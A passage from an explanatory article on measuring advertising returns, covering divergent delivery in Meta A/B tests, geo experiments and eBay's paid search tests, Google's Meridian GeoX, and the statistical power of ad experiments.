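| Quants as a share of people who see the ad | 42% | 74% |
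| Average effect in the test | 20 | 24 |
| Average effect if both audiences were 57% Quants | 23 | 20 |

Ad A works better than ad B on both Poets and Quants, but ad B wins the test because more of its audience are Quants, who respond well to both ads. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined figures. The advertiser could not detect it because Meta does not report results for Poets and Quants separately.

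Adding a held-out group for each ad does not solve the problem. Two accurate lift tests would still find effects of 20 and 24, because each measures the effect on the people its own ad reached. The error is treating the difference between those effects as a difference between the ads.

Braun and Schwartz encountered the problem in a real test with held-out groups that they ran on Facebook for the City of Detroit's recruiters. The platform showed 14 ads to 96,150 people over three weeks. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers. For two unrelated charity ads, the figures were 57.0% and 50.8%.

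Most of these gaps are small, and an analyst could correct for gender alone by reweighting the results. Braun and Schwartz worry that the optimizer relies mostly on information that advertisers never see, so the hidden differences could be much larger. They could not tell from their data whether those differences were larger.

### How often the audiences differ

Burtch and colleagues could look at the hidden information, including the 72 numbers that Meta's ad ranking uses to describe each user. They compared groups using the standardized difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If one group averages 320 friends and the other 300, and the standard deviation is 100, the standardized difference is 0.2. Researchers often use 0.2 as the point where a difference begins to matter, though they don't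 firmly agree on it.

In the 3,204 lift tests, 0.16% of standardized differences exceeded 0.2, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests. This is strong evidence that divergent delivery is widespread, but the two percentages are not quite comparable. The lift-test analysis counted people, while the A/B analysis counted a 10% sample of ad displays. Some A/B tests may have had as few as 30 sampled displays per ad, and at that size chance alone would produce a difference above 0.2 more than 40% of the time.

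The share of differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level supports the same conclusion. It was 25% in the A/B tests, compared with about 5% in the lift tests. This share also depends on the size of the tests, since a trivial difference can be significant in a large test and an important one may not be in a small test. Counting the same person several times may have inflated the 25% too, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

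Advertisers cause some of the imbalance themselves, because they often set different target audiences, budgets or goals for the two ads. Burtch and colleagues therefore looked separately at 46,912 A/B tests in which these settings and the bids were the same for both ads.

| Campaign goal | Tests | Standardized differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 612 | 5.1% |
| Conversions | 8,173 | 14.4% |
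| Leads | 1,227 | 22.9% |
| Engagement | 20,865 | 27.6% |
| Traffic to a website | 16,035 | 28.8% |

Ads with identical settings can still reach different audiences. Imbalance was lowest for awareness campaigns, in which the system maximizes the number of people reached and gives little weight to how they might respond. For the other goals, it selects people likely to take a particular action, and those people can differ from one ad to the next.

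### Meta's reply, and the settings that helped

Burtch and colleagues call divergent delivery "a purposeful feature" of A/B tests, because an advertiser choosing between two ads wants to know how each will perform with the optimizer running. If ad B does better because the optimizer can find a better audience for it, that is a good reason to run ad B.

Braun and Schwartz largely accept this. They advise advertisers to keep using the tool if they will run the winning ad on the same platform with the same settings. But they object to using the results to decide what to put on television or how to position a brand, which some large companies do. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about academic marketing research.

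The two sides disagree about whether an advertiser can prevent divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz describe claims that certain settings ensure balance as "at best, conjecture". They also doubt that platforms will offer a switch to turn off divergent delivery, since matching ads to people is profitable. An insider at one major platform recalled hearing that building such a switch would take two to three years of engineering work.

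Burtch and colleagues tested the settings on Meta's own data. Of the 612 awareness tests, they kept only those in which each ad was a single still image and people saw it about once on average. Three tests qualified, covering about 360,000 people, and none of the standardized differences exceeded 0.2. They also searched two years of older data and found 17 more tests, in which 2.8% of the standardized differences exceeded 0.2.

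They also reported a case study that one of them had run, with five ads and over 1.8 million displays in four days. The study limited displays to one per person per week and showed the ads only in Facebook's news feed. Again, no difference exceeded 0.2.

These results make it likely that careful settings reduce divergent delivery a great deal, but 21 tests are too few to show that they do so reliably. The researchers also chose the first 20 partly by how often people ended up seeing the ads, which an advertiser cannot fully control in advance. Burtch and colleagues say that no configuration guarantees balance.

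Meta employs four of the five authors, and three of them own its stock, so the company had a large part in judging its own tests. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because they lack the data.

Advertisers can check only age and gender. Burtch and colleagues offer a rule of thumb based on the t-statistic, which measures the size of a difference relative to what chance would typically produce. If it exceeds 1.5 for gender or any age group, the hidden characteristics are probably unbalanced too. A lower figure is encouraging but does not prove balance.

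Outside researchers have since used these settings. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, showed about a million Facebook users the same post with different comments beneath it, to see how the comments affected engagement. They chose reach as the goal, split the budget evenly and tried to limit each person to one display. By their most conservative estimate, they spent enough to reach over 95% of the potential audience in the chosen areas, which left the optimizer little room to select people. The four groups were almost identical in age and gender, and men made up 52.2% to 52.5% of each.

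Reaching nearly everyone is a sensible safeguard, and it does not require access to Meta's hidden data. It is more suitable for a researcher comparing messages than for a shop selling shoes. The shop would have to stop targeting likely buyers during the test, and the winning ad might not sell the most once the optimizer is choosing the audience again.

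## What happens when ads are withheld from whole regions?

A lift test depends on the platform at every stage, but an advertiser can avoid most of that dependence by withholding ads from regions instead of individual people. In this method, called a geo experiment, a shop stops advertising in some regions, continues in others, and compares total sales in the two groups. Chen and Au (2019), in *Robust Causal Inference for Incremental Return on Ad Spend*, describe the method as a standard tool for measuring online advertising at Google, where they worked.

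The shop needs daily sales for each region and must be able to change its ad spending there. It can get the sales from its order system and the spending from its ad accounts. Google's *Prepare your pretest data* tells advertisers to count all sales, not just those credited to ads, because attribution rules could distort the result. The shop therefore doesn't need to know who saw an ad, what the platform predicted or which auctions it won. It can also count sales in physical stores, which a platform may have trouble linking to the people who saw the shop's ads.

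This makes the method useful for checking a closed system. *Advertising Incrementality Measurement Using Controlled Geo-Experiments* (2020) applied it to a Universal App Campaign, an automated Google product for promoting apps, because ad networks often don't give advertisers data on individual users. The advertiser still relies on the platform to keep ads out of the paused regions, but can partly check this because sales credited to ads should almost disappear there.

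### From choosing regions to the cooldown

The shop first divides its market into regions where the platform can target ads and the shop can count sales. American advertisers often use the 210 Designated Market Areas defined by the research firm Nielsen, most of which correspond to a large metropolitan area.

A geo experiment assigns regions to groups at random. Because regions differ in size, a simple draw could put New York and Los Angeles in the same group. Vaver and Koehler, in *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments*, recommend ranking regions by past sales, grouping regions of similar rank into small sets, and randomizing within each set. They found that this narrowed the confidence interval by 10% or more.

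During a pre-period, ads run as usual everywhere, which gives the shop a baseline for each region. Google asks for a sales history at least three times as long as the planned test, and a year or more if the business is seasonal. The shop then changes its spending in one group of regions and keeps it the same in the other. It must not move regions between groups midway, even if a region is doing badly.

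After the test, spending returns to normal everywhere, but the shop keeps measuring the results. In one of Vaver and Koehler's examples, extra clicks stopped as soon as the extra spending did. In another, extra sales in physical stores continued for some time because people took time to decide and visit. Google's *Implementation of geo testing* recommends this cooldown period if purchases may lag behind ads, and estimates that the whole process takes 7 to 14 weeks.

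### Turning sales into a return

Suppose the shoe shop pauses its ads in 20 regions for four weeks and leaves them running in 20 others.

| | Ads paused | Ads running |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the four weeks before | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Sales in the four test weeks | $530,000 | $550,000 |
| Change | +$30,000 | +$50,000 |

Looking only at the paused regions, the shop might conclude that it sells more without ads. But sales rose everywhere, perhaps because the weather improved, and they rose less where the ads were off. The difference-in-differences estimate removes the shared rise:

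effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T is total sales in the regions where spending changed, C is total sales in the other regions, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and during the test. Here the effect is $30,000 − $50,000, or −$20,000, so pausing the ads cost the shop about $20,000 in sales. The calculation assumes that sales in the two groups would have changed by the same amount if spending had not changed.

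Pausing also saved money. The shop can work out how much by applying the same formula to its spending, and then divide one result by the other:

incremental ROAS = effect on sales ÷ effect on spending

If the pause reduced spending by $40,000, the incremental ROAS is −$20,000 ÷ −$40,000, or 0.5. Each dollar of advertising brought in 50 cents of sales, so the ads lost money even before counting the cost of the shoes.

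Synthetic control replaces the simple comparison with a forecast. An analyst finds the weighted mix of unchanged regions whose sales most closely tracked a changed region's sales before the test. Denver's sales, for instance, might have closely followed a mix of 60% Portland and 40% Kansas City. The analyst uses that mix to predict what Denver's sales would have been during the test without the change in ads. The estimated effect is the gap between predicted and actual sales. Meta's GeoLift software uses a version of this method both to choose test regions and to estimate the effect, according to mlsynth's *GeoLift Market Selection (GEOLIFT)*. Chen and Au warn that such forecasts depend on strong assumptions, above all that the earlier relationship between the regions continues during the test.

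Chen and Au developed Trimmed Match to limit the effect of badly matched regions. The advertiser sorts its regions into pairs and randomly chooses one region in each pair to get the change in ad spending. If X is the difference in spending within a pair, Y is the difference in sales, and θ is the true incremental return on ad spend (ROAS), then Y − θX is the part of the sales difference that ads don't explain. Random assignment makes this remainder equally likely to be positive or negative. Trimmed Match drops the pairs with the highest and lowest remainders, then finds the θ at which the rest average zero. The choice of pairs to drop depends on θ, so a computer has to solve for both together. If a big employer closed in one region during the test, the method would probably drop that pair. Trimmed Match assumes that ads earn the same return everywhere, although Chen and Au's simulations suggest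 that moderate differences do little harm.

*Supergeo Design* (2023) describes Trimmed Match as often more precise than the simple ratio of sales to spending. Grouping regions better before the test can improve precision further. *Optimized Supergeo Design* (2025) combines regions into larger, better-balanced units. This reduced the typical error of Trimmed Match from 0.074 to 0.024 in simulations with 200 regions and an average estimated return of about 2. The simulations used tidy synthetic data, so the gain may be smaller with real data.

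### eBay stops advertising on its own name

The best-known use of these methods began at eBay in 2012. The company managed over 100 million keywords and keyword combinations with algorithms that it updated daily and that fed automatically into the Google, Microsoft and Yahoo search engines. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis ran the experiments while working for eBay and report them in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2014).

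The first tests covered searches that included eBay's own name, such as "ebay shoes". Someone who types that probably wants to go to eBay, and a free link to the site usually appears just below the ad. If the person clicks the ad, eBay pays for a visit it would have had anyway.

In March 2012, eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google. Clicks from Microsoft's engine fell by 5.6%, but by only 0.5% after Blake and colleagues used traffic from the other search engines to adjust for seasonal changes.

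They describe this as 99.5% of the forgone clicks coming back through free results. That slightly overstates the recovery, because the 0.5% lost is a share of all clicks, paid and free. According to a footnote, the loss was about 1.5% of paid clicks, so about 98.5% of them came back. The estimate is also uncertain. Given its standard error, the true loss could be anywhere from zero to about 4% of all clicks.

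Two further tests supported the same conclusion. When eBay paused the ads on Google in July 2012, traffic from Google fell by 3%, but without a comparison group eBay could not tell how much of the drop was seasonal. In January 2013 it ran a geo experiment in Germany, pausing the ads in 8 of the 16 states, chosen at random, and found no measurable effect on revenue.

### Sixty days without the other keywords

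Ads on other searches, such as "cell phone" or "used gibson les paul", had a better chance of working, because the people searching might not have thought of eBay. To test them, eBay stopped bidding on all such keywords for 60 days in regions with about 30% of its American traffic. It limited the test to those regions in case the ads were very profitable.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) added an unusual step to the random assignment, described in *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"*. They picked 133 of the 210 regions at random and split them into groups of 68 and 65. They discarded several splits in which the two groups' past sales had not moved together, then tossed a coin to decide which group would lose its ads. The group of 68 lost its ads, leaving 142 regions for comparison.

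Sales credited to Google ads fell by over 72% in the paused regions, while total sales hardly moved. Because the regions with ads were about 30% larger on average, Blake and colleagues measured the effect in proportion to sales:

ln(sales in region *i* on day *t*) = β × (1 if ads are on, 0 if off) + day effect + region effect + noise

The day effect accounts for anything that changes sales everywhere, such as a holiday, and the region effect for lasting differences between places. β is then roughly the percentage by which the ads raise sales. The estimate was 0.66%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

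To turn this into a return on investment, they used eBay's American revenue *R*, about $2,881 million a year, and its spending on search ads *S*, about $51 million:

ROI ≈ β ÷ (1 + β) × *R* ÷ *S* − 1

The ads brought in roughly $19 million of revenue for $51 million of spending, an ROI of −63%. Blake and colleagues compared this ROI with what an analyst would have found by relating revenue to spending in the weeks before the test.

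| Method | ROI |
|---|---|
| Regression of revenue on spending | 4,173% |
| The same regression, allowing for region and date | 1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% (95% interval −124% to −3%) |

The paper's introduction gives the second figure as "over 1,400%", which doesn't change the conclusion. An advertiser pays for a search ad only when someone clicks it, so its spending rises whenever more people are looking for things to buy. Revenue rises at the same time, and the regression attributes the whole increase to the ads. Controlling for region and date removes some of this error, but far too little.

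The experiment's interval narrowly excludes a profit and includes −100%, the result if the ads had caused no sales at all. The interval does not account for errors in the revenue and spending figures, which Blake and colleagues took from public sources because eBay's own were confidential. The spending figure, $51 million, came from a news report published in 2010. If eBay had actually spent 5% less, the interval would have included a small profit.

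A second calculation in the supplement, which relates revenue to spending in each region, strengthens the evidence of a loss. The estimated return is about 20 cents per dollar spent, an ROI of −80%, and the interval again excludes breaking even. Together, the results are strong evidence that the ads lost money in the short run, but much weaker evidence of how much.

### The customers the ads did reach

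The ads did affect some people. Blake and colleagues estimated the effect separately for users grouped by how often they had bought from eBay in the previous year. The ads brought in more new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two items, but the effect was close to zero among people who had bought more often. The ads also increased purchases by customers who had not bought anything for over a year, but had little effect on those who had bought within the past month or two.

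Most of the ad money was wasted on frequent shoppers, who accounted for most of the sales credited to the ads. Even people who bought more than 50 things a year made 4% of their purchases after clicking an ad. Frick and colleagues found the same kind of waste in a retargeting experiment.

The type of product made no clear difference. Across 378 categories, fewer than 5% of the estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce.

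Clicks made eBay's ads look more effective than they were. For every 100 paid clicks eBay lost when the ads stopped, its total clicks fell by about 58, because free results replaced the rest. But many of the lost clicks came from people who went back and forth between Google and eBay while shopping, and most of those people still reached the site and bought something.

About six weeks into the regional test, eBay stopped advertising on its own name throughout the United States. The change affected both groups of regions, so it should not have biased the comparison. Companies often defend ads on their own names as a way to keep rivals from buying the top spot. Blake and colleagues saw no sign that rivals moved in after eBay stopped, although some retailers bid on phrases such as "ebay shoes" both before and after.

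### Would a small shoe shop get the same result?

Blake and colleagues expect their eBay findings to apply to other famous brands but not necessarily to small or new companies. Almost all Americans who shopped online in 2012 already knew about eBay. A new shoe shop has few regular customers to waste ad money on, so nearly everyone who sees its ads resembles the new and occasional users on whom eBay's ads worked. The shop may also appear far down the free search results.

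Vaver and Koehler give a more favorable example, in which one of Google's advertisers showed search ads in half of its regions. The advertiser paid a reported $2.40 per click, and the experiment's estimated cost per *extra* click was $3, so about 80% of the paid clicks were ones it would not otherwise have had. That share is far higher than eBay's for ads on searches for its own name, though eBay's experience shows that extra clicks may not lead to extra sales.

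The −63% is also a short-run figure. New customers may keep buying for years, and Blake and colleagues did not try to estimate the value of those later purchases. They doubt that including it would change their conclusion about eBay, since so much of the spending went to reaching people who already knew the site, but it could easily matter for a business whose ads mostly bring in new customers.

Search advertising has changed a lot since 2012. Pausing a Performance Max campaign in some regions would test its search ads together with all its other channels. The reason for eBay's loss remains, because platforms still optimize for total conversions and likely buyers still click on ads. But an advertiser today would have to run its own test to find out how large any loss is. Google's *Types of experiments* suggests testing ads on a company's own name by switching them off.

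### Google's Meridian GeoX

That guide belongs to Meridian GeoX, free open-source software for planning and analyzing geo experiments. *Drive profitable growth with new data and measurement tools* (Malhotra, 2026) announced its general release on September 10. The software works with any platform that can target ads by region, including Google's competitors, and advertisers can use the results to calibrate Google's marketing mix model.

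GeoX offers three ways to change spending. A "go-dark" test pauses existing ads in some regions, as eBay did. A "holdback" test launches a new campaign in some regions only. A "heavy-up" test raises spending in some regions to show whether a bigger budget would be profitable. It can also help when current spending is too small for a pause to have a visible effect.

To plan a test, the software groups regions into clusters, four by default, by the size, trend and recurring patterns of their sales, then assigns regions at random within each cluster. It generates up to 100,000 possible splits, checks the best against past data that it did not use to build them, and gives the advertiser a ranked list. Google's *Design Module* specifies that, by default, the regions with changed spending can account for at most 30% of conversions.

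The current version estimates the effect with time-based regression. Kerman, Wang and Vaver (2017) developed this method in *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework*, partly for countries with few usable regions. It uses data from before the experiment to estimate how the two groups' total sales relate, then forecasts what sales in the changed regions would have been without the change. Google plans to add synthetic control.

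The software then checks whether chance could explain the result. It splits the unchanged regions into pretend test and comparison groups, following the same rules as the real split, and estimates an "effect" for each split. Since nothing was changed in those regions, these effects are noise. If only 4 of 499 pretend effects are as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 4) ÷ (499 + 1), or 0.01. Google's *Robust inference* argues that completely random splits would make a poor benchmark, because they might compare big cities with small towns, which the real design would never do.

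Google says that GeoX makes testing more than 31% cheaper for large advertisers than other open-source tools do, but the evidence is thin. PPC Land traced the figure to a product manager who cited internal benchmarks in a livestream on September 9, but did not name the other tools, give the number of tests or define a large advertiser. Jiao, Li and Sinn (2026) also report in *Meridian GeoX* that the software significantly reduces the budgets tests need, but they do not quantify the saving in their abstract.

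The product manager linked the 31% to running several tests against one shared comparison group. Sharing the group would plausibly save money for a company that wants to test YouTube and Meta ads at once, since it needs only one set of unchanged regions. It doesn't help a company with a single question, and Google's guide recommends a single test in that case because it takes fewer regions and a smaller budget.

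According to Google's *FAQs*, GeoX recommends a "significantly higher budget" than one of the company's older tools. The older tool evaluated its test designs on the same data it had used to build them, so it could underestimate the noise in a live test and recommend a test too small to give a clear answer. If that explains the difference, the higher budget is a more realistic estimate of what a test needs.

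Independent comparisons of the software would help, because the choice of tool can affect the result. Recast's *Geo-experiment Simulation Study* ran 32,000 simulated experiments with four leading open-source tools and found that they differed, sometimes sharply, in how often they reported effects that did not exist or missed real ones. Recast sells measurement products, so it isn't neutral either.

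GeoX also has practical limits. It analyzes one outcome per run, so a shop that wants to plan for both new and returning customers needs two designs. It can compare each of two campaigns with no campaign, but it does not test whether the difference between the two campaigns is significant. The software is free, but according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Launches Meridian GeoX Globally*, advertisers still have to pay for staff, data, computing and the ads themselves.

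### Few regions, open borders and local surprises

Regional tests have far fewer units to randomize than tests on individual people, which can include millions. GeoX needs at least 10 regions, and Google recommends 50 to more than 100. eBay's German test had 16 regions. Random assignment left its two groups 5% apart in sales before the test began, and the standard error was about 1% of sales. An effect of 0.66%, the size eBay found for its other keywords in the United States, would have been too small to distinguish from random variation.

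Smaller regions would give the advertiser more regions to compare, but people would cross the borders more often. Someone who lives in a paused suburb may see the ad at work in the city and order the shoes that evening. The shop would count that sale in the paused suburb, making the ads look less effective than they are. *Randomized Experimental Design via Geographic Clustering* (2016) criticizes hand-drawn regions for ignoring how web users move around, and proposes a way to measure how well a set of regions works.

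eBay had this problem. Sales credited to ads did not fall to zero in the paused regions, partly because Google sometimes misjudged where people were, and partly because eBay located buyers by their home address even if they were traveling. If the remaining 28% of credited sales means that 28% of the ads' effect leaked across borders, the true ROI would be about −49%, and the interval would include a profit. Blake and colleagues argue that their estimates based on how much spending changed in each region avoid the problem, and the more precise of these also comes to −63%.

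The optimizer can also distort the comparison by moving money between regions. If a campaign has a fixed daily budget and an advertiser blocks it in half the country, the system may spend the unused money in the other half. The test then compares no advertising with more advertising than usual, instead of with the normal amount. To avoid this, Google recommends making a separate copy of the campaign with its own budget. It also advises allowing extra time for automated bidding to adjust, and turning off any lift tests on the same campaign, since those would hide the ads from some people in regions that are supposed to see them.

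Local events, such as a storm, a rival's new store or a burst of local television advertising, are harder to prevent, and they can change sales in one region and not in others. These events tend to even out across 100 regions, but with only 10, one storm in the largest region could decide the result. Google suggests matching local marketing across the two groups and leaving out any region where the advertiser knows that something unusual is coming.

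## How small a failure can an experiment detect?

Geo experiments are imprecise partly because they have few regions to compare, but tests on millions of individuals can be imprecise too. Most people buy nothing from a particular retailer in a given week and a few spend a lot, so sales vary widely for reasons unrelated to ads. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 large experiments in which American retailers and brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million on ads. The median confidence interval on return on investment (ROI) was over 100 percentage points wide. An interval of that width might run from a loss of half the ad budget to a 50% profit.

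### What the 25 experiments could detect

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. An earlier version of the study, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), reports each experiment's power to answer progressively harder questions. Lewis and Rao treated a power of about 91% as sufficient.

| What the advertiser wants to tell apart | Experiments with enough power |
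|---|---|
| Ads that broke even from ads that had no effect | 10 of 25 |
| A 50% ROI from a 0% ROI | 3 of 25 |
| A 10% ROI from a 0% ROI | 0 of 25 |

Nine of the experiments would probably have failed to detect any effect from ads that broke even. The median experiment would have needed nine times as many people to tell a 50% return from a 0% return. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many to tell a 10% return from a 0% return.

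In the median experiment, the standard deviation of sales was about ten times the average. Financial firms had an even harder problem, because a person either opens an account worth around $1,000 or brings in nothing.

These were large, well-known companies, and Lewis and Rao say the results may not apply to small firms or new products. Many of the experiments were also less efficient than they could have been, because the advertisers had to consider their budgets and other goals. But eBay's 60-day regional test also produced an interval about 120 points wide.

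### Why it takes 18 million people

Suppose an experiment has *N* people in each group, and individual sales have a standard deviation of σ. The average sales of one group then have a variance of σ²/*N*. The difference between two groups has twice that variance, so its standard error is σ√(2/*N*). Dividing the effect on average sales, Δ, by this standard error gives the test statistic:

t = √(*N*/2) × Δ/σ

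Lewis and Rao apply the formula to a typical campaign, based on the medians from their retail experiments. The ads cost $0.14 a person, and the retailer keeps half of its sales revenue after paying for the goods. Each person must therefore spend an extra $0.28 for the ads to break even, or $0.35 for a 25% ROI. Over the two weeks of the campaign, sales average $7 a person with a standard deviation of $75.

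With a million people in each group and a true ROI of 25%, the expected *t* is √500,000 × 0.35/75, or about 3.3. A result usually counts as significant at the 5% level if *t* exceeds 1.96, so the experiment would very probably show that the ads had some effect.

Showing that they made a profit is much harder. The retailer must tell $0.35 from $0.28, a difference of $0.07, and the expected *t* falls to 0.66. For 80% power, it needs to be about 2.8. That is 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four-fifths of the estimates clear the threshold despite random variation. Solving for *N* gives:

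*N* = 2 × (2.8 × 75 ÷ 0.07)² = 18 million people per group

The difference is a fifth as large, so the experiment needs 25 times as many people to have the same power. Each group would need 18 million people, and the ads for one group would cost about $2.5 million.

Lewis and Rao use the Super Bowl to show how quickly such requirements become impossible to meet. They imagine that an advertiser could show a commercial to a random half of the viewers. A company would need annual revenue of at least $2.08 billion to afford this test. But with a 50% margin and revenue above $1.73 billion, a company's sales would be too noisy to distinguish a 5% return from breaking even. No company with that margin could therefore both afford the test and detect a 5% return.

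### Failures too small to see

When an experiment is used as an audit, failures below a certain size are hard to distinguish from noise. The formula gives the chance that a test of the typical campaign would show a statistically significant loss.

| True ROI | 1 million people per group | 18 million people per group |
|---|---|---|
| −100% (the ads do nothing) | 75% | Over 99% |
| −50% | 26% | Over 99% |
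| −25% | 10% | 80% |

With a million people per group, the retailer would usually detect the loss from completely useless ads. But if the optimizer lost only 25 cents of every dollar, nine tests in ten would fail to detect it, and the retailer would have little evidence for cutting the budget.

Gradual deterioration is even harder to detect. If the ROI fell from 25% to 0% between two tests, the retailer would have to compare two uncertain estimates. Their difference has twice the variance of either one, so each test would need 36 million people per group.

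Lewis and Rao suspect that weak feedback lets very different beliefs about advertising persist. The online brokerages E*Trade and TD Ameritrade had similar businesses and the same reported margins, but E*Trade spent about seven times as large a share of its revenue on ads. This comparison is suggestive at best, because companies can have other reasons for choosing different strategies.

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out a fault in the optimizer or show that the ads failed. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment on almost 1.6 million customers of a North American retailer. The ads appeared to raise sales by nearly 5%, which would have meant a return of almost 100%, but the effect was not significant. If the ads had only broken even, the test would have had a 21% chance of detecting any effect. The confidence interval would have been a better guide than the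 significance test, because a manager who took the result to mean "no effect" might have canceled an excellent campaign.

Significant results from weak experiments tend to overstate returns. Suppose the typical campaign has a true ROI of 25%, but each group has only 100,000 people. By the standard Lewis and Rao use in this example, an estimate is significant if it exceeds 1.65 standard errors, which is about $0.55 a person, or an ROI of 97%. About three-quarters of such tests would produce no significant result, and the estimates from the rest would average an ROI of around 170%.

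The exaggeration grows as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites Gelman and Carlin's calculation for a study with 6% power. Such a study's statistically significant results would exaggerate the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

Choosing the best of several campaigns also favors lucky results. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared corrections for this bias and found none that was best in every situation. The uncorrected estimates were a good guide to which option to choose but tended to overstate how well it would do. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proposes using results from other experiments to make the winners' estimates less extreme, because repeating the experiments on a large scale would cost too much. An advertiser that increases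 a campaign's budget after one impressive test should therefore expect a smaller effect next time.

### More data without random assignment

Adding records does not remove bias, as Gordon and colleagues found with Facebook's logs. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show to one person, for a business that earns $30 on each purchase. The ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. They calculate that if the people who see the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times the ad's break-even effect.

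The figure of 600 is correct only if "10%" means ten percentage points, such as a purchase rate of 15% instead of 5%, because ten percentage points is 600 in 6,000. If "10%" means a relative difference, such as 5.5% instead of 5%, the bias would be 30 times the effect of the ad, which would still make the comparison useless.

In the typical campaign, if the people who see the ads would have spent 10% more than others anyway, that adds $0.70 to the average of $7, twice the effect of ads that earn a 25% ROI. If the ads did earn 25%, an analyst who attributed the whole difference in spending to them would report an ROI of 275%.

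Bias can also hide a real effect. Lewis and colleagues report that when researchers ignored the control group in the experiment on 1.6 million customers and compared people who had seen the ads with people who had not, the estimate was three times as large as the experiment's and had the opposite sign. This happened because people who spent more time on Yahoo tended to buy less from the retailer.

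### Getting more from each test

The easiest way to detect smaller failures is to use data the advertiser already has on its customers. An analyst can subtract a multiple of each person's past spending from their spending during the test. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes this method, called CUPED. Random assignment makes past spending equal in the two groups on average, so the adjustment reduces noise without adding bias. It works less well if people's spending habits change between the two periods.

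Controlling for past sales reduced the variance by as much as 40% in Lewis and Rao's experiments. Even a 50% reduction would shrink the standard error by only 29%, as much as doubling the number of people would. The typical campaign would then need 9 million people per group instead of 18 million.

Some advertisers gain much less from data on customers' characteristics and history. Johnson, Lewis and Reiley (2017) report in *When Less Is More* that such data improved precision by only 5% in an experiment on 3 million Yahoo users. Removing sales that the ads could not have affected, such as purchases by people who would never have seen the ads, improved it by 31%, equivalent to increasing the experiment to 5.3 million users.

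The figure of 18 million already reflects this second improvement, because the calculation covers only people who saw the ads or would have seen them. If half of the eligible people saw the ads and the retailer compared everyone, as Meta does in its lift tests, the effect per person would be half as large and the retailer would need about 72 million people per group.

Spending more on each person also makes the estimate of ROI more precise. One retailer in Lewis and Rao's study spent $0.11 a person in one campaign and $0.39 in another. The standard error of the ROI was 57 percentage points in the first campaign and 15 in the second, although the retailer measured sales per person about equally precisely in both. But a heavy campaign may test more advertising than the company normally buys, and the extra ads may be less effective.

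Counting purchases after the ads have stopped can make an experiment less precise, because each extra week adds noise while the effect usually fades. Lewis and Rao show that another week helps only if its effect is more than half the average effect of the earlier weeks. If the ads raised sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the effect in the third week would have to exceed 1.75%. But stopping the count early misses late purchases. Extending the campaign itself is different, since the new ads can produce new effects.

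Advertisers can also measure an outcome that is more common than a purchase, such as a website visit. Among the Google experiments that Johnson and colleagues pooled, 195 of 347 showed a significant increase in visits, while 53 of 184 showed a significant increase in conversions. But the extra visitors were less likely to buy than ordinary visitors. At the median, a 10% increase in visits went with only a 5.1% increase in conversions, so an advertiser that assumed both rose by the same percentage would have overvalued its ads.

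Pooling many experiments gives a much more precise average. Most of the 184 tests were inconclusive on their own, but together they leave almost no doubt that the ads increased conversions. A retailer could similarly combine eighteen tests with a million people per group to learn whether its ads usually make a profit. Lewis and Rao point out that the average would not help much in judging a particular campaign, because one weak result would hardly change what the retailer already believed. A precise average also would not reveal rare harms.

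### What can a $5,000 test show?

Google accepted only advertisers with medium or large budgets into the experiments that Johnson and colleagues studied, because the researchers thought the results would be too imprecise for smaller ones. Google has since opened testing to far more advertisers. In *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025), it announced that a test that might once have cost more than $100,000 could now cost $5,000, and promised conclusive results up to 50% more often.

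The main statistical change is a prior, an estimate of the likely effect that Google forms before seeing the test's results. Google's *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift* describes a prior based on past campaign data, including the type of campaign and the kind of product. Google combines the prior with the test's results to calculate the probability that the ads increased conversions, which it calls the certainty of lift. It also reports an 80% interval, which is narrower than a 95% interval from the same data.

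For the typical retail campaign, $5,000 would pay for ads to about 36,000 people. With a control group of the same size and no prior, the 95% interval would extend about 390 percentage points on either side of the estimated ROI. Such a test would be almost useless to the large retailers that Lewis and Rao studied.

Small companies can do better, especially if they count purchases instead of dollars. Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data* warns that the value of sales varies more than their number. Google also requires at least 1,000 observed conversions. Suppose a shop spends $5,000 on a test with equal groups and records 1,000 purchases in total. The table shows two possible results, calculated without a prior.

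| Eligible group | Held-out group | Extra purchases (80% interval) | Cost per extra purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 525 | 475 | 10 to 90 | About $55 to $500 |
| 600 | 400 | 160 to 240 | About $21 to $31 |

In the first case, the ads probably had some effect, but the shop can't tell whether they were a bargain or a waste. The second result is precise enough to guide a decision. Such a result is most plausible for a new business that, unlike eBay, would have few customers without its ads.

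A prior can make the first result more precise, but it can also hide a failure. Suppose similar campaigns cause 50 extra purchases on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and this one records 500 purchases in each group. The estimate from this campaign's data alone is zero extra purchases. Combining the data with the prior raises the estimate to about 26 and gives an 89% probability that the ads worked. That is reasonable if the campaign resembles the earlier ones. But an audit is supposed to catch campaigns that have gone wrong, and the prior moves their results toward the average of past campaigns. In its explanation, Google does not specify how much weight the prior gets, so it could change the result of a real test by more or less than in this example.

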